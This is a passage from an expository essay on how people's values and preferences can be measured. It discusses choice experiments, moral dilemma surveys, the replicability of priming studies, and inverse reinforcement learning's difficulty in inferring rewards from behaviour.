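People may also be unable to rank some options against each other. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) tested for this with bets, including some with unclear odds. In the first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit models that assume both complete preferences and certainty independence. Certainty independence means that combining two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportions, never changes which one a person prefers. Either assumption could have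 been wrong, so Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to separate the two explanations. In that experiment, about half of the participants behaved as a model with incomplete preferences predicts, and choice mistakes didn't explain the pattern.

Choices between bets can point to a gap in a person's preferences, as in the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone would be happy to let a coin decide between a bet with unknown odds and a 40% chance of winning £10. If they would still rather toss the coin when the 40% rises to 50%, they may be unable to rank the two bets. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites experiments on such choices as a reason not to assume that people's actions reflect their preferences. The experiments also suggest that some choices that seem irregular are an orderly response to not having a preference.

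Defenders of surveys accept that the method matters, but argue that careful design makes answers less arbitrary. The gambling experiments partly support this. Asking for buying prices made the predicted reversals less frequent, but eleven of fourteen students still made them despite careful instructions and real money. The idea that people construct their preferences also has limits, since nobody needs to construct a preference for winning $16 over winning $4. The problem arises mostly when each option is better in some way, and an assessor has to ask about such options to learn how much a value counts.

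### Whom should the car spare?

Moral choices might be more settled than choices between bets, because people take them more seriously. The largest attempt to collect them is the Moral Machine, a website whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in size and in their members' age, sex, social status and other traits. The website collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

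Because the details of each dilemma varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately. The probability of sparing young people was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old people, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. They also strongly favoured humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. The visitors were volunteers, and many were young men, so their choices do not represent those of the world's population.

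The visitors also had no way to say that a characteristic shouldn't count. In a reply published in 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat the two kinds of people equally. Most people chose this option for characteristics such as age, sex and status.

Both results can be true. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 10 want cars to favour women over men and 90 think sex should be irrelevant. If everyone has to choose whom to spare, and 70 of the 90 break the tie in favour of the women, the researcher counts 80 votes to 20. This result looks like a strong preference for sparing women, but 90% of the group would reject a rule that cars should favour them.

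The equal-treatment option is ambiguous, because a car whose brakes have failed will still hit somebody. "Treat them equally" could mean choosing at random, staying on course, or ignoring age but still counting heads. The option also gives respondents a respectable way to avoid an unpleasant question. The forced choice measures what people would pick if they had to, while the revised question measures whether they think the feature should matter. The revised question is more relevant to whether someone *values* young lives more.

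Researchers who train AI systems on human feedback have a similar problem, because they often show people two responses and record only which one they prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that this omits how strong the preference is, the reason for it, and whether the person is thinking of their own taste or the public good. They analysed 1,500 answers in which people described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Many of these people distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do if a user asked, which a single comparison can't express.

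### The same patients on another day

Researchers usually ask each moral question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same ones in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 cases, and six of these came back in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them. One of the hard cases in the second study was:

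| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

Overall, 53% of the answers favoured patient A. The researchers measured each person's stability as the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so the lowest possible figure is 50%. Average stability for this case was 86%. Four cases across the two studies really divided people, and average stability on those ranged from 86% to 90%. It was about 99% when nearly everyone agreed on the patient. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed in the second study were perfectly stable on all six cases.

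These percentages make people look more consistent than they would in an ordinary retest. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable, but their answers in two randomly chosen sessions would differ 36% of the time. The spread of scores for one of the hard cases suggests that about a fifth of the participants would give different answers if a researcher asked them twice. So if a researcher questioned people before and after a documentary, many would answer differently even if the film had no effect.

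Haste doesn't seem to be the cause. In the hard cases, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the case above. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since one of the easy cases also had five. The best-supported explanation is that people waver when the decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using the model

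log(probability of A / probability of B) = β₁(a₁ − b₁) + β₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years of life gained, and β₁ is the person's weight for it. If the right-hand side is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either patient. If it is 2, they choose A about 88% of the time, and if it is 4, about 98%. In the hard cases, people whose weights put the two patients further apart were more stable, with a correlation of 0.43. The method itself may produce part of this correlation, because about a fifth of the answers used to estimate the weights came from the repeated cases. If someone kept switching between two patients, those answers would have brought the patients' estimated scores closer together.

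The team also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from two models of the same person matched 80% of the time on average, only slightly more often than predictions from models of two different people, which matched 73% of the time. When the team generated answers from a fixed rule, predictions from models of different sessions still matched only 89% of the time. About half of people's apparent inconsistency could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers.

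A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can reasonably pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their view, though the day would still matter to the patients. The samples were also small, mostly American and made up of people with nothing at stake, so doctors might be more consistent. Still, Boerstler and colleagues report that 8–20% of participants in earlier research on sacrificing some people to save others also changed their answers, so the instability isn't limited to decisions about kidneys.

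### Things people won't sell

Other people are so sure of their answer that they refuse to make the comparison. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call a value *protected* if a person thinks they should not trade it for anything, especially money. For example, someone might refuse any amount of money to let a developer drain a marsh, and find the offer insulting.

A method that relies on trade-offs cannot represent a refusal to trade. Suppose researchers ask 100 people how much compensation they would need for the loss of a marsh. Ninety name sums that average £200, and ten say that no amount would be enough. The average is £200 if the researchers drop the refusals, £180 if they record them as zero, and £1,180 if they record them as £10,000, the highest sum on the form. The median is safer because it requires only that the refusals rank above every sum that anyone named, but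 it does not show how strongly a minority objects.

A person who refuses an option may be following a rule about what they will do, rather than putting one value above everything else. Suppose Ana says she won't fly at any price. If she puts lower emissions above everything else, she should also prefer a 40-hour train that emits 20 kg to the 14-hour coach that emits 25 kg. If she just has a rule against flying, she can take the coach, and an assessor who gave her an enormous *k* would wrongly predict that she takes the train.

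Some refusals are also less firm than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often accepted a trade after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Other people object only to taking money. A person who would never sell the marsh might give it up to save a larger one, so the assessor should offer something other than money before concluding that they won't trade.

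### Checking the answers

An assessor can look for most of these problems by asking Ana more questions. The simplest check is to repeat a question. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper on kidney allocation, proposes sampling people's answers over time to separate deeply held views from fleeting judgements. The assessor could hide the choice between the plane and the train among questions about other journeys and repeat it over several weeks. Two or three repeats are not enough, because someone who goes against their usual choice 10% of the time will still give the same answer three times in a row 73% of the time.

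Repeating the question wouldn't have caught the student with the two bets, so the assessor should also change the format. Suppose Ana chooses the £110 train over the £60 plane, but says she would pay at most £120 for the train and £150 for the plane. By those figures, the train is worth £10 more to her than it costs and the plane £90 more, so she should fly. It is better to show her both answers, ask which she wants to keep, and report the conflict if she stands by both, than to average the answers and hide it.

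The third check is to vary the quantity. Suppose Ana would pay £36 to avoid 30 kg of CO2. Then *k* is £1.20 per kg, and the train ranks first. But suppose she would pay only £39 to avoid 130 kg, which is how much less the train emits than the plane. Then *k* is 30p per kg, and the plane ranks first. The second answer is the better guide to this journey because it is based on the actual difference in emissions, but neither answer gives a rate that the assessor can apply to other trips.

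Finally, Ana should be able to choose neither ticket and give one of three reasons: "they are equally good", "I can't compare them" or "I won't put a price on this". If she says they are equally good, the £5 discount from the small-improvement argument can test that. If she can't compare them, forcing her to pick one would record a preference she doesn't have.

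## Estimating how much a value changes preferences

An assessor who has measured Ana's concern for nature and her preferences still has to work out how much the concern affects the preferences. Most psychologists who study this compare people to see whether those who care more about a value also act on it more. Their studies mostly record behaviour, or people's reports of it, so they provide only indirect evidence about preferences. A few researchers run experiments to see what happens when they try to change a value or remind people of one.

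### How closely values and behaviour go together

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared the ten values in Schwartz's circle with common behaviours chosen to express them. The links were strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, self-direction and universalism (which includes protecting nature), and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide some of the effect. If everyone in an office is expected to help a colleague who asks, people who don't care much about benevolence will help too, so helping is weak evidence that someone holds the value.

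Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, started from behaviour instead. They took 209 ordinary acts from an existing inventory that nobody had designed with values in mind. A sample of 703 Poles reported how often they had done each act in the past year, and about two weeks later they filled in the 57-item portrait questionnaire. The team then correlated each act with each of the 19 values, adjusting for age and gender. Some of the results for protecting nature were:

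| Act | Correlation with valuing nature |
|---|---|
| Changed a habit to have less impact on the environment | 0.25 |
| Composted food scraps or yard waste | 0.21 |
| Read poetry | 0.19 |
| Gardened | 0.17 |
| Went fishing or hunting | 0.14 |
| Picked up litter | 0.10 |
| Used public transportation | 0.05 |
| Traveled by train or plane | 0.03 |

Valuing nature was more closely associated with reading poetry than with picking up litter. The last item would not help with Ana, because it counts taking the plane and taking the train as the same act.

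Most of the study's correlations between values and individual acts were weak. They were higher when the team combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value into a single score. These scores correlated with the values at between 0.25 and 0.45, with an average of 0.32. The correlation for protecting nature was 0.34.

Adding acts together helps because each act has causes of its own. Whether someone composts depends on whether they have a garden, and whether they use buses depends on where they live. These influences partly cancel out in a total. If *n* acts have an average correlation of *r* with the value and *ρ* with one another, and vary equally, the correlation between the value and their total is

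*nr* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The ten acts for nature had an average *r* of 0.17, so a total of 0.34 implies that *ρ* was about 0.16.

These totals are too high, though, because the team picked the ten acts using the same people's answers. If valuing nature had no connection with any of the 209 acts, the ten highest correlations in a sample of 703 people would still average about 0.09 by luck. If those ten acts were also as closely related to one another as the real ones, their total would have a correlation of about 0.18 with valuing nature. The real figure is well above that, so luck can't explain all of it. Finding out how much luck does explain would require testing the same ten acts on new people.

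### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A straight-line prediction of one measure from another accounts for a share of the first measure's variance equal to the square of their correlation. For a correlation of 0.3, that share is 9%.

Among 100 travellers, 50 are above the median in how much they value nature, and 50 are above the median in how often they act on it. If both scores follow a normal distribution and their correlation is 0.3, the share of people on the same side of both medians is ½ + arcsin(0.3)/π, or about 60%. So 30 of the 50 who care more also act more, compared with 20 of the 50 who care less. The difference between the groups is noticeable, but it doesn't help much in predicting what one person will do. Someone who values nature more than 84% of people do would be expected to act on it more than about 62% do.

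Imprecise questionnaires lower correlations, but they are not the main problem here. The three questions about nature had an alpha of 0.86 in the Polish sample, so correcting for noise in those scores would only raise the correlation from 0.34 to about 0.37.

A low correlation also doesn't mean that a value has little impact, because a correlation compares different people, not the same person with and without the value. For example, nearly everyone who cooks for friends cares about not poisoning them. Because this concern is so widely shared, it explains almost none of the differences between cooks, but they would cook very differently without it.

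The link between a value and behaviour may also be stronger among people who care more about that value. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) estimated correlations at different points in the distribution of a value's importance and found this pattern for self-reported behaviour. It held even for spending on clothes and shoes, which depends heavily on people's circumstances.

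Ana's sums show one way this can happen. Suppose a third of travellers value an hour at £5, a third at £15 and a third at £30, and they all choose between the £60 plane and the £110 train. If they value avoiding a kilogram of CO2 at nothing, or at 50p, they all fly. At £1 a third of them take the train, at £1.50 two-thirds do, and at £2 everyone does. Extra concern about CO2 doesn't change a traveller's choice until it outweighs the considerations of time and money.

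However, the explanation may simply be that low scores are noisier. Lake and colleagues found that scores for most values were less stable among people who cared less about them, and noisier scores correlate more weakly with everything, including behaviour.

### Correlation without impact

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the value caused the behaviour. In most of these studies, people report both their own values and their own behaviour, and someone who wants to seem green can exaggerate both. Skimina and colleagues reduced this risk by letting people use nicknames and by asking about values and behaviour in different sessions, but the same person still answered both questionnaires.

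A third factor may cause both the value and the act. For example, half of a group of 200 people might have a garden. Gardens make people fonder of nature, so 70 of the 100 people with gardens value it highly, compared with 30 of the 100 without. Gardens also make composting easy, so 80% of people with gardens compost and 10% of people without them do, regardless of how much they value nature.

| | People | Number who compost |
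|---|---|---|
| Value nature highly | 70 with gardens, 30 without | 56 + 3 = 59 |
| Do not | 30 with gardens, 70 without | 24 + 7 = 31 |

In this example, valuing nature has no effect on whether anyone composts, yet people who value nature are 28 percentage points more likely to compost. The correlation is about 0.28, higher than the 0.21 in the Polish study. Researchers can adjust for having a garden if they think to ask about it, but not for causes they haven't measured.

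Behaviour can also influence values. Someone who composts for a year because the council gave her a bin may come to see herself as a person who cares about nature. The order of events in the Polish study doesn't rule this out, because people reported their behaviour over the past year and then described their current values.

Some of the highest correlations have the further problem that the behavior is close to being part of what the questionnaire asks about. For example, attending religious services had a correlation of 0.33 with valuing tradition, but Schwartz's definition of tradition includes preserving religious traditions.

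Correlations can also hide real effects. Skimina and colleagues discuss acts that express one value for some people and an opposing value for others. One person may volunteer to help her neighbours and another to impress an employer. If there are similar numbers of each, volunteering will have no correlation with either value, even though one of the two motivated every volunteer.

### Changing a value by experiment

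Experiments avoid many of these problems, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in gardens, upbringing and everything else. But it is hard to change one of a person's values without changing anything else about them.

In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tried this with 175 students at Cardiff University. Each student ranked 16 values. The experimental groups then saw a fictitious average ranking for Cardiff students, with one kind of value in the top four places. For example, one group was told that their fellow students cared most about loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace. Students in the experimental groups compared the ranking they saw with their own and explained in writing why students might hold those values. A control group memorised terms from a passage about memory. Finally, everyone ranked 16 other values.

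The group that had read about loyalty and equality moved similar values, such as honesty and social justice, up by an average of 2.3 places, and moved values such as wealth and authority down by 2.6 places. Values about novelty or about order and custom hardly changed compared with the control group. In the other experimental groups, too, the promoted kind of value rose and the opposite kind fell.

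When people rank values, some must fall if others rise, but this doesn't explain why the losses were concentrated on the opposite side of the circle. The result makes it harder to estimate the effect of a single value. If a campaign made Ana care more about nature, it might also make her care less about success, and so she might worry less about arriving late. Her switch to the train would then reflect both changes.

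The experiment also didn't measure behaviour. The students ranked values minutes after reading what their peers supposedly thought, and some may only have been conforming. The experimenters excluded the only nine who said they suspected the study was about changing values.

### Reminding people of their values

Reminding people of a value is easier than changing it. Psychologists call incidental reminders *priming*, for example when someone unscrambles sentences that include words like "helpful". In terms of Dietrich and List's model, a prime is supposed to make certain properties of the options salient without changing how the person weighs them.

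*Motivated decision-making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) is the best-known work on environmental values. It reports six studies of how values affect choices once something has activated them. Priming environmental values made people pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight, and choose greener products, but only when those values were central to how they saw themselves. In another study, people gave more after becoming more self-focused, but again only if altruistic values were central to them.

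If this is right, the average effect of a reminder could be very misleading. Suppose a reminder moves 20% of the people who hold the value centrally from the plane to the train, and nobody else. If 30% of a population holds it centrally, the average effect is 6 percentage points. Forgetful Ana, who cares about nature but books by time and price, might respond to the reminder, while a traveller who doesn't care about nature would ignore it.

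Maio and colleagues primed opposing values in four further experiments with Cardiff students. They predicted that priming a value would encourage behaviour that fits it and discourage behaviour that fits the opposing value.

| Students | Values primed | Behaviour measured | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | tradition or stimulation | how far they denied having bad traits, compared with an average student | 110 after tradition, 117 in the control group, 121 after stimulation |
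| 58 | security or self-direction | how soon they replaced a leaky pen or used wipes, from 1 (never) to 4 (early) | 3.2 after security, 2.8 in the control group, 2.3 after self-direction |
| 60 | self-direction or security | share of unknown quiz answers they asked about | 46% after self-direction, 36% in the control group, 24% after security |
| 112 | achievement or benevolence | words found in a puzzle, and time volunteered for unpaid research | more words after achievement, more time after benevolence |

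All the averages are in the predicted order, but some of the evidence is weak. In the first of these experiments, the primes had no significant effect on how students rated themselves on *good* traits. In the pen and quiz experiments, the two primed groups differed from each other, but neither differed from the control group at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The problem with the last result is instead that it is so large. Students who had sorted words like "helpful" volunteered almost two standard deviations more time than those who had sorted words like "ambitious", which is roughly the gap in height between men and women. That would be a remarkably large effect for a few minutes of sorting words.

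### Whether priming replicates

One reason to be suspicious is that small experiments can only detect large effects. With 19 people in each group, as in the pen experiment, the observed difference has to be at least about 0.66 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were half that size, every significant result would exaggerate it, and journals tend to publish significant results.

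*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of priming experiments. The original studies averaged 63 participants, and the replications averaged 434.

| Who ran the replication | Attempts | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the original authors | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
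| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The independent results on priming varied no more than chance would produce. They should have varied more if priming depends, as its defenders say, on subtle features of the setting that other laboratories may fail to reproduce. A general lack of skill isn't a convincing explanation for the failed replications either, because more than 160 researchers worked on them.

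Other reviews are more favourable. *From Primed Concepts to Action* combined 352 effects from 133 studies and found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. Effects were stronger for goals and behaviours that people valued more, which fits what Verplanken and Holland found. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 351 studies and concluded that priming is real even after statistical corrections for bias. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) rejects that conclusion, arguing that small samples, flexible analysis and selective publication have produced a misleading record.

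The independent replications deserve more weight because a review of published experiments inherits whatever bias led to their publication, and nobody knows exactly how much to correct for. The replications also directly challenge one of the ideas behind the Cardiff experiments, whose word puzzle followed a 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues in which achievement words improved people's performance. Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated that study with 98 people and then with 66, and found no effect either time (*Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, 2013).

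Verplanken and Holland may still be right about environmental values, but an assessor shouldn't rely on their result, or on the four Cardiff experiments, until independent teams have replicated them. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* (Yang, 2025) still describes the experiments that make values more accessible as a small body of research.

### A question beside the till

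Bouwman, Bolderdijk and colleagues (2022) reminded people of a value directly, by asking them the question in their paper's title, *Do you consider animal welfare to be important?* In their online study, 735 Dutch meat-eaters imagined having lunch at a zoo or a hospital. Some first answered the question about animal welfare, some a similar question about health, and the rest neither. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to eat a vegetarian lunch was 3.11 after the animal welfare question, 2.93 after the health question and 2.67 with no question.

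The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team excluded 14 people who said that animal welfare was not important to them. The group that wasn't asked this question must have included some similar people, but the team couldn't identify them. If all 14 had given the lowest possible answer about lunch, including them would lower their group's average from 3.11 to 2.99. The gap between the groups would shrink from 0.44 to 0.32, so the exclusions could explain some of the effect but probably not all of it.

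The team then tested this in a real zoo restaurant. Over 29 days, they alternated between no posters and three kinds of poster near the till, and counted the burgers customers bought.

| Posters | Share of burgers that were vegetarian |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| "Convenient choice: the animal-friendly choice for the same (menu)price" | 6.5% |
| "Do you consider animal welfare to be important?" | 9.9% |
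| Both messages | 9.1% |

This is better evidence about preferences than a questionnaire, since the customers were buying their lunch. The share of burgers sold that were vegetarian was twice as high with the question about animal welfare as with no posters. But any poster about vegetarian burgers might have caused some of that increase. The fairest test of the question is to compare it with the ordinary message, and the difference there was 3.4 percentage points. The restaurant sold 1,883 burgers. If sales were about equal under the four conditions, the margin of error on this difference is around 3.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. A reliable test would need about 1,000 burgers for each poster.

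Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats each burger as an independent choice. Families order together, and the posters changed only every two to four days, so a school trip or a rainy weekend could affect one condition more than another. On the other hand, the ordinary message also mentioned animals, so it may have reminded some customers of the same value. In that case, the comparison understates the effect of a reminder.

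As with the documentary about emissions, the experiment measures the effect of displaying a question, not the full effect of caring about animals. Some customers would have ordered a vegetarian burger for the animals' sake without any poster, and they are already counted in the 4.7%. Others may have changed their order because the question made them feel watched.

### Three routes from a value to an act

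Sagiv and Roccas (2021) point out in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?* that psychologists know relatively little about how values influence behaviour. They group the possible mechanisms under three principles: accessibility, interpretation and control. For Ana, accessibility is whether protecting nature comes to mind when she books, and interpretation is whether she sees flying as harmful to nature. Control is whether the choice is hers, which it might not be if her employer buys the tickets.

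Reminders affect how accessible a value is. Skimina and colleagues studied accessibility more directly in a second study, which recorded 9,416 acts. They asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important various values were to them while they did it. Someone can value kindness in general without having it in mind while doing the laundry, and researchers can use this method to detect the difference. But people may infer the value from the act. A person who has just been praying will probably say that tradition was important at the time, whether or not it was the reason.

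Interpretation has received less attention, but it may explain many of the weak correlations. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) argue that a value can motivate a specific act only if the person regards the act as an example of acting on that value (a *value instantiation*). Someone who cares about nature will favour or oppose electric cars depending on whether they think the cars help or harm the environment.

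They tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,724 people, most of them American. Participants read about three decisions: whether to hire an immigrant for an IT job, whether to share a ride with a stranger, and whether to take a training course. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose one of three descriptions. For example, the job applicant had suffered discrimination, been accused of sexual harassment, or neither. The table shows how much people's intention to go ahead, on a seven-point scale, changed for each extra point they gave the value on a six-point scale.

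| Value and decision | Described as serving the value | Neutral | Described as going against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and justice: hire the applicant | +0.52 | +0.32 | −0.39 |
| Personal safety: share the ride | +0.03 | −0.70 | −0.56 |
| Following rules: take the course | +0.20 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

People who cared more about justice were keener to hire the applicant who had suffered discrimination and less keen to hire the one accused of harassment. If a researcher had combined the two groups in equal numbers, the link between valuing justice and willingness to hire would have been only about +0.07. The researcher might have concluded that valuing justice hardly mattered, even though it was strongly related to the decision in both groups.

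The neutral descriptions show that people also bring their own beliefs. Nobody had told the middle group that the driver was dangerous, but those who valued safety were still much less willing to get in the car.

The experiment has three limits. The participants' decisions were hypothetical. An accusation of harassment also changes the facts of the case, so the participants weren't just interpreting the same act differently. Finally, the researchers randomised the descriptions but not the values, so the results show that a description can change the link between a value and a decision, but not that the value caused the decision.

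Similar differences can arise between countries. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research which found that saving water was a typical example of environmentalism in Brazil but not in the UK, while choosing greener transport was typical in the UK but not in Brazil. A researcher who used transport choices to measure the effect of environmental values might therefore find a stronger effect among British people, even if Brazilians cared just as much about the environment.

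Thinking about a typical example of a value can affect behavior more than thinking about an atypical one, even when everyone agrees that both fit the value. In experiments by Maio and others, people thought about discrimination based on either gender or left-handedness. They considered the two equally unfair, but thinking about gender discrimination, the more familiar example, had a stronger effect on whether they later discriminated against someone.

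### Weak values or the wrong acts?

The weak correlations could mean that values don't matter much in everyday decisions, or that researchers have paired values with acts that people don't connect with those values.

Studying the wrong acts is clearly part of why values correlate weakly with behavior. Nobody chose the 209 acts in the Polish study because they expressed values, and the act most obviously about the environment had the highest correlation with protecting nature. The reversals in Ponizovskiy and colleagues' experiment also show that a correlation can be near zero even when there are strong links in opposite directions.

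But choosing better acts doesn't always produce strong links. Bardi and Schwartz picked behaviours to suit each value and still found only marginal links for four of the ten values. A poor match between value and act also doesn't easily explain the zoo restaurant's results. A vegetarian burger is an obvious way to act on a concern for animals, and the poster with both messages said that it cost the same, but only 9.1% of the burgers sold while that poster was up were vegetarian. In the online study, about 94% of the meat-eaters who answered the question said that animal welfare was important to them. If the restaurant's customers were similar, most of them cared about animals, had just read a question about animal welfare, and ordered meat anyway. The most likely explanation is that their concern was real but weaker than their habits or their liking for meat.

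Researchers can also use a wrong pairing as an excuse. If caring about nature doesn't predict flying, they can always say that the travellers must not have seen flying as harmful. To prevent this, they should ask about that belief before looking at the bookings. Suppose half the travellers believe that flying harms nature. If the correlation between caring about nature and taking the train is 0.4 in that half and zero in the other, the overall correlation will be about 0.2, and the wrong pairing explains why it is so low. If the correlation is 0.2 in both halves, the belief makes no difference, so the pairing doesn't explain the low correlation.

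On current evidence, values are related to behaviour, but the relationship is usually modest and depends on what people think their actions mean. It is still uncertain how much of the relationship is causal, because the largest experimental effects come from a method whose results independent teams have been unable to replicate.

### Estimating the effect for one person

All these studies compare groups, but an assessor may want to know about Ana. The assessor could run an experiment on her alone. Suppose she takes 40 similar trips over a few years, and her booking app shows the emissions for a random half of them. She takes the train on 12 of the 20 trips where she sees the figures and on 6 of the 20 where she doesn't.

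The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few trips the 95% margin of error is about 29 points, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 60 points. Ana may also remember the figures from earlier bookings, which would make the two sets of trips more alike and hide part of the effect. The assessor would still need to know why the figures mattered to her. She might have chosen the train because she cared about the climate, or because her employer could see what she booked.

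## Inferring values from choices alone

An online travel company may have years of Ana's bookings, but no questionnaire and no chance to run an experiment on her. It could still try to infer what she cares about using *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method from AI research. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the researcher supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The inverse method starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares it with a very similar method that economists have used since the 1980s.

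### From behaviour to a reward function

The observer records what the agent does, assumes a rule by which the agent turns rewards into choices, and searches for rewards that would produce the recorded behavior under that rule.

The usual assumption is that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that it picks better options more often but not always. For Ana's plane and train, this gives

log(probability of plane / probability of train) = (train's total cost − plane's total cost) / σ

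where σ measures, in pounds, how erratic she is. On the earlier figures, the train costs her £140 more than the plane in time and money, and she subtracts *k* pounds for each of the 130 kg of CO2 it saves. The difference in total cost is therefore 140 − 130*k*.

Suppose she makes the journey 11 times and flies on 9 of them. The left-hand side is log(9/2), or about 1.5. The estimate of *k* then depends on σ:

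| Assumed σ | Inferred *k* |
|---|---|
| £20 | 85p |
| £50 | 50p |
| £100 | −8p |

In the last row, Ana seems to like emissions slightly. The observer could estimate σ from her bookings at different fares, since a less erratic traveller responds more sharply to a change in price.

Most applications involve sequences of choices, so planning matters more. If Ana buys a £30 railcard in January, her purchase makes sense only because she expects to buy train tickets later. Researchers therefore describe the environment as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A common algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function, works out how a noisily rational agent with those rewards would behave, compares this with the real behaviour, and adjusts the guess until the two match.

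Inferring a reward function from an agent's choices can predict behaviour well, even if the function isn't the one the agent has. Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had set aside for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

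### What stays open when the agent is rational

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If an observer doubles all of Ana's rewards, or adds ten to each, her ranking of the options stays the same.

Another kind comes from seeing too few choices. Ana's plane ticket and a purchase of the cleaner seat would together show only that *k* is between about 33p and £1.08. Economists would call *k* *partially identified*, because the data narrow it to a range but not to a single number. Choices at other fares would narrow the range further.

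When an agent takes a sequence of steps, observers can disagree about how much it values each step and still predict the same behaviour. Suppose Ana walks to the station and boards a train. One observer thinks she is neutral about both steps, while another thinks she enjoys the walk by 10 points and dislikes boarding by 10 points. If every walk to the station ends with boarding, both observers arrive at the same total and predict the same behaviour. But if the trains stopped running, the second observer would expect her to keep walking to the station for fun. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem, in which offsetting bonuses and penalties make no difference to behaviour in one environment but lead to wrong predictions in another.

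Watching the agent in more than one environment can solve this problem. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. For example, if Ana stays at home during a week of cancelled trains, she wasn't walking to the station for pleasure.

### One ticket, three planners

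All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent makes choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the agent's *policy* π, which is what it does in each situation. A pair is compatible with the policy if

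*p*(*R*) = π

Many pairs can be compatible with the same policy. Suppose the booking page lists the plane first and the train second, and Ana takes the plane. Here are three explanations, using her earlier totals:

| Planner | Reward from plane | Reward from train | Attitude to a kilogram of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | −165 | −240 | a cost of 50p |
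| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | 165 | 240 | a benefit of 50p |
| Indifferent: takes the first option listed | 0 | 0 | none |

All three versions of Ana buy the same plane ticket, but their values differ. Rational Ana prefers the plane, although she dislikes its emissions. Anti-rational Ana prefers the train, but she always picks the option she likes less. Her rewards are rational Ana's with the signs reversed, so she enjoys long journeys, high fares and pollution. Indifferent Ana doesn't care how she travels. An airline that cut its emissions would please rational Ana, disappoint anti-rational Ana and make no difference to indifferent Ana.

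Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner fits the behaviour whichever reward function it is paired with, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

The ambiguity matters to anyone acting on Ana's behalf. Suppose her rewards can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and an assistant has to book either the plane or the train. If it books the plane, she could lose 2 points, because the plane might be worth −1 to her and the train 1. She could lose just as much if it books the train. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1 point, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes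 the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

### Why more observations don't help

Further tests can rule out some explanations of Ana's choices, but however many bookings the observer collects, some planner that ignores rewards will always reproduce them all. If the website listed the train first and Ana still flew, she clearly wasn't just taking the first option. But she might have another habit unrelated to her rewards, such as always taking the fastest option.

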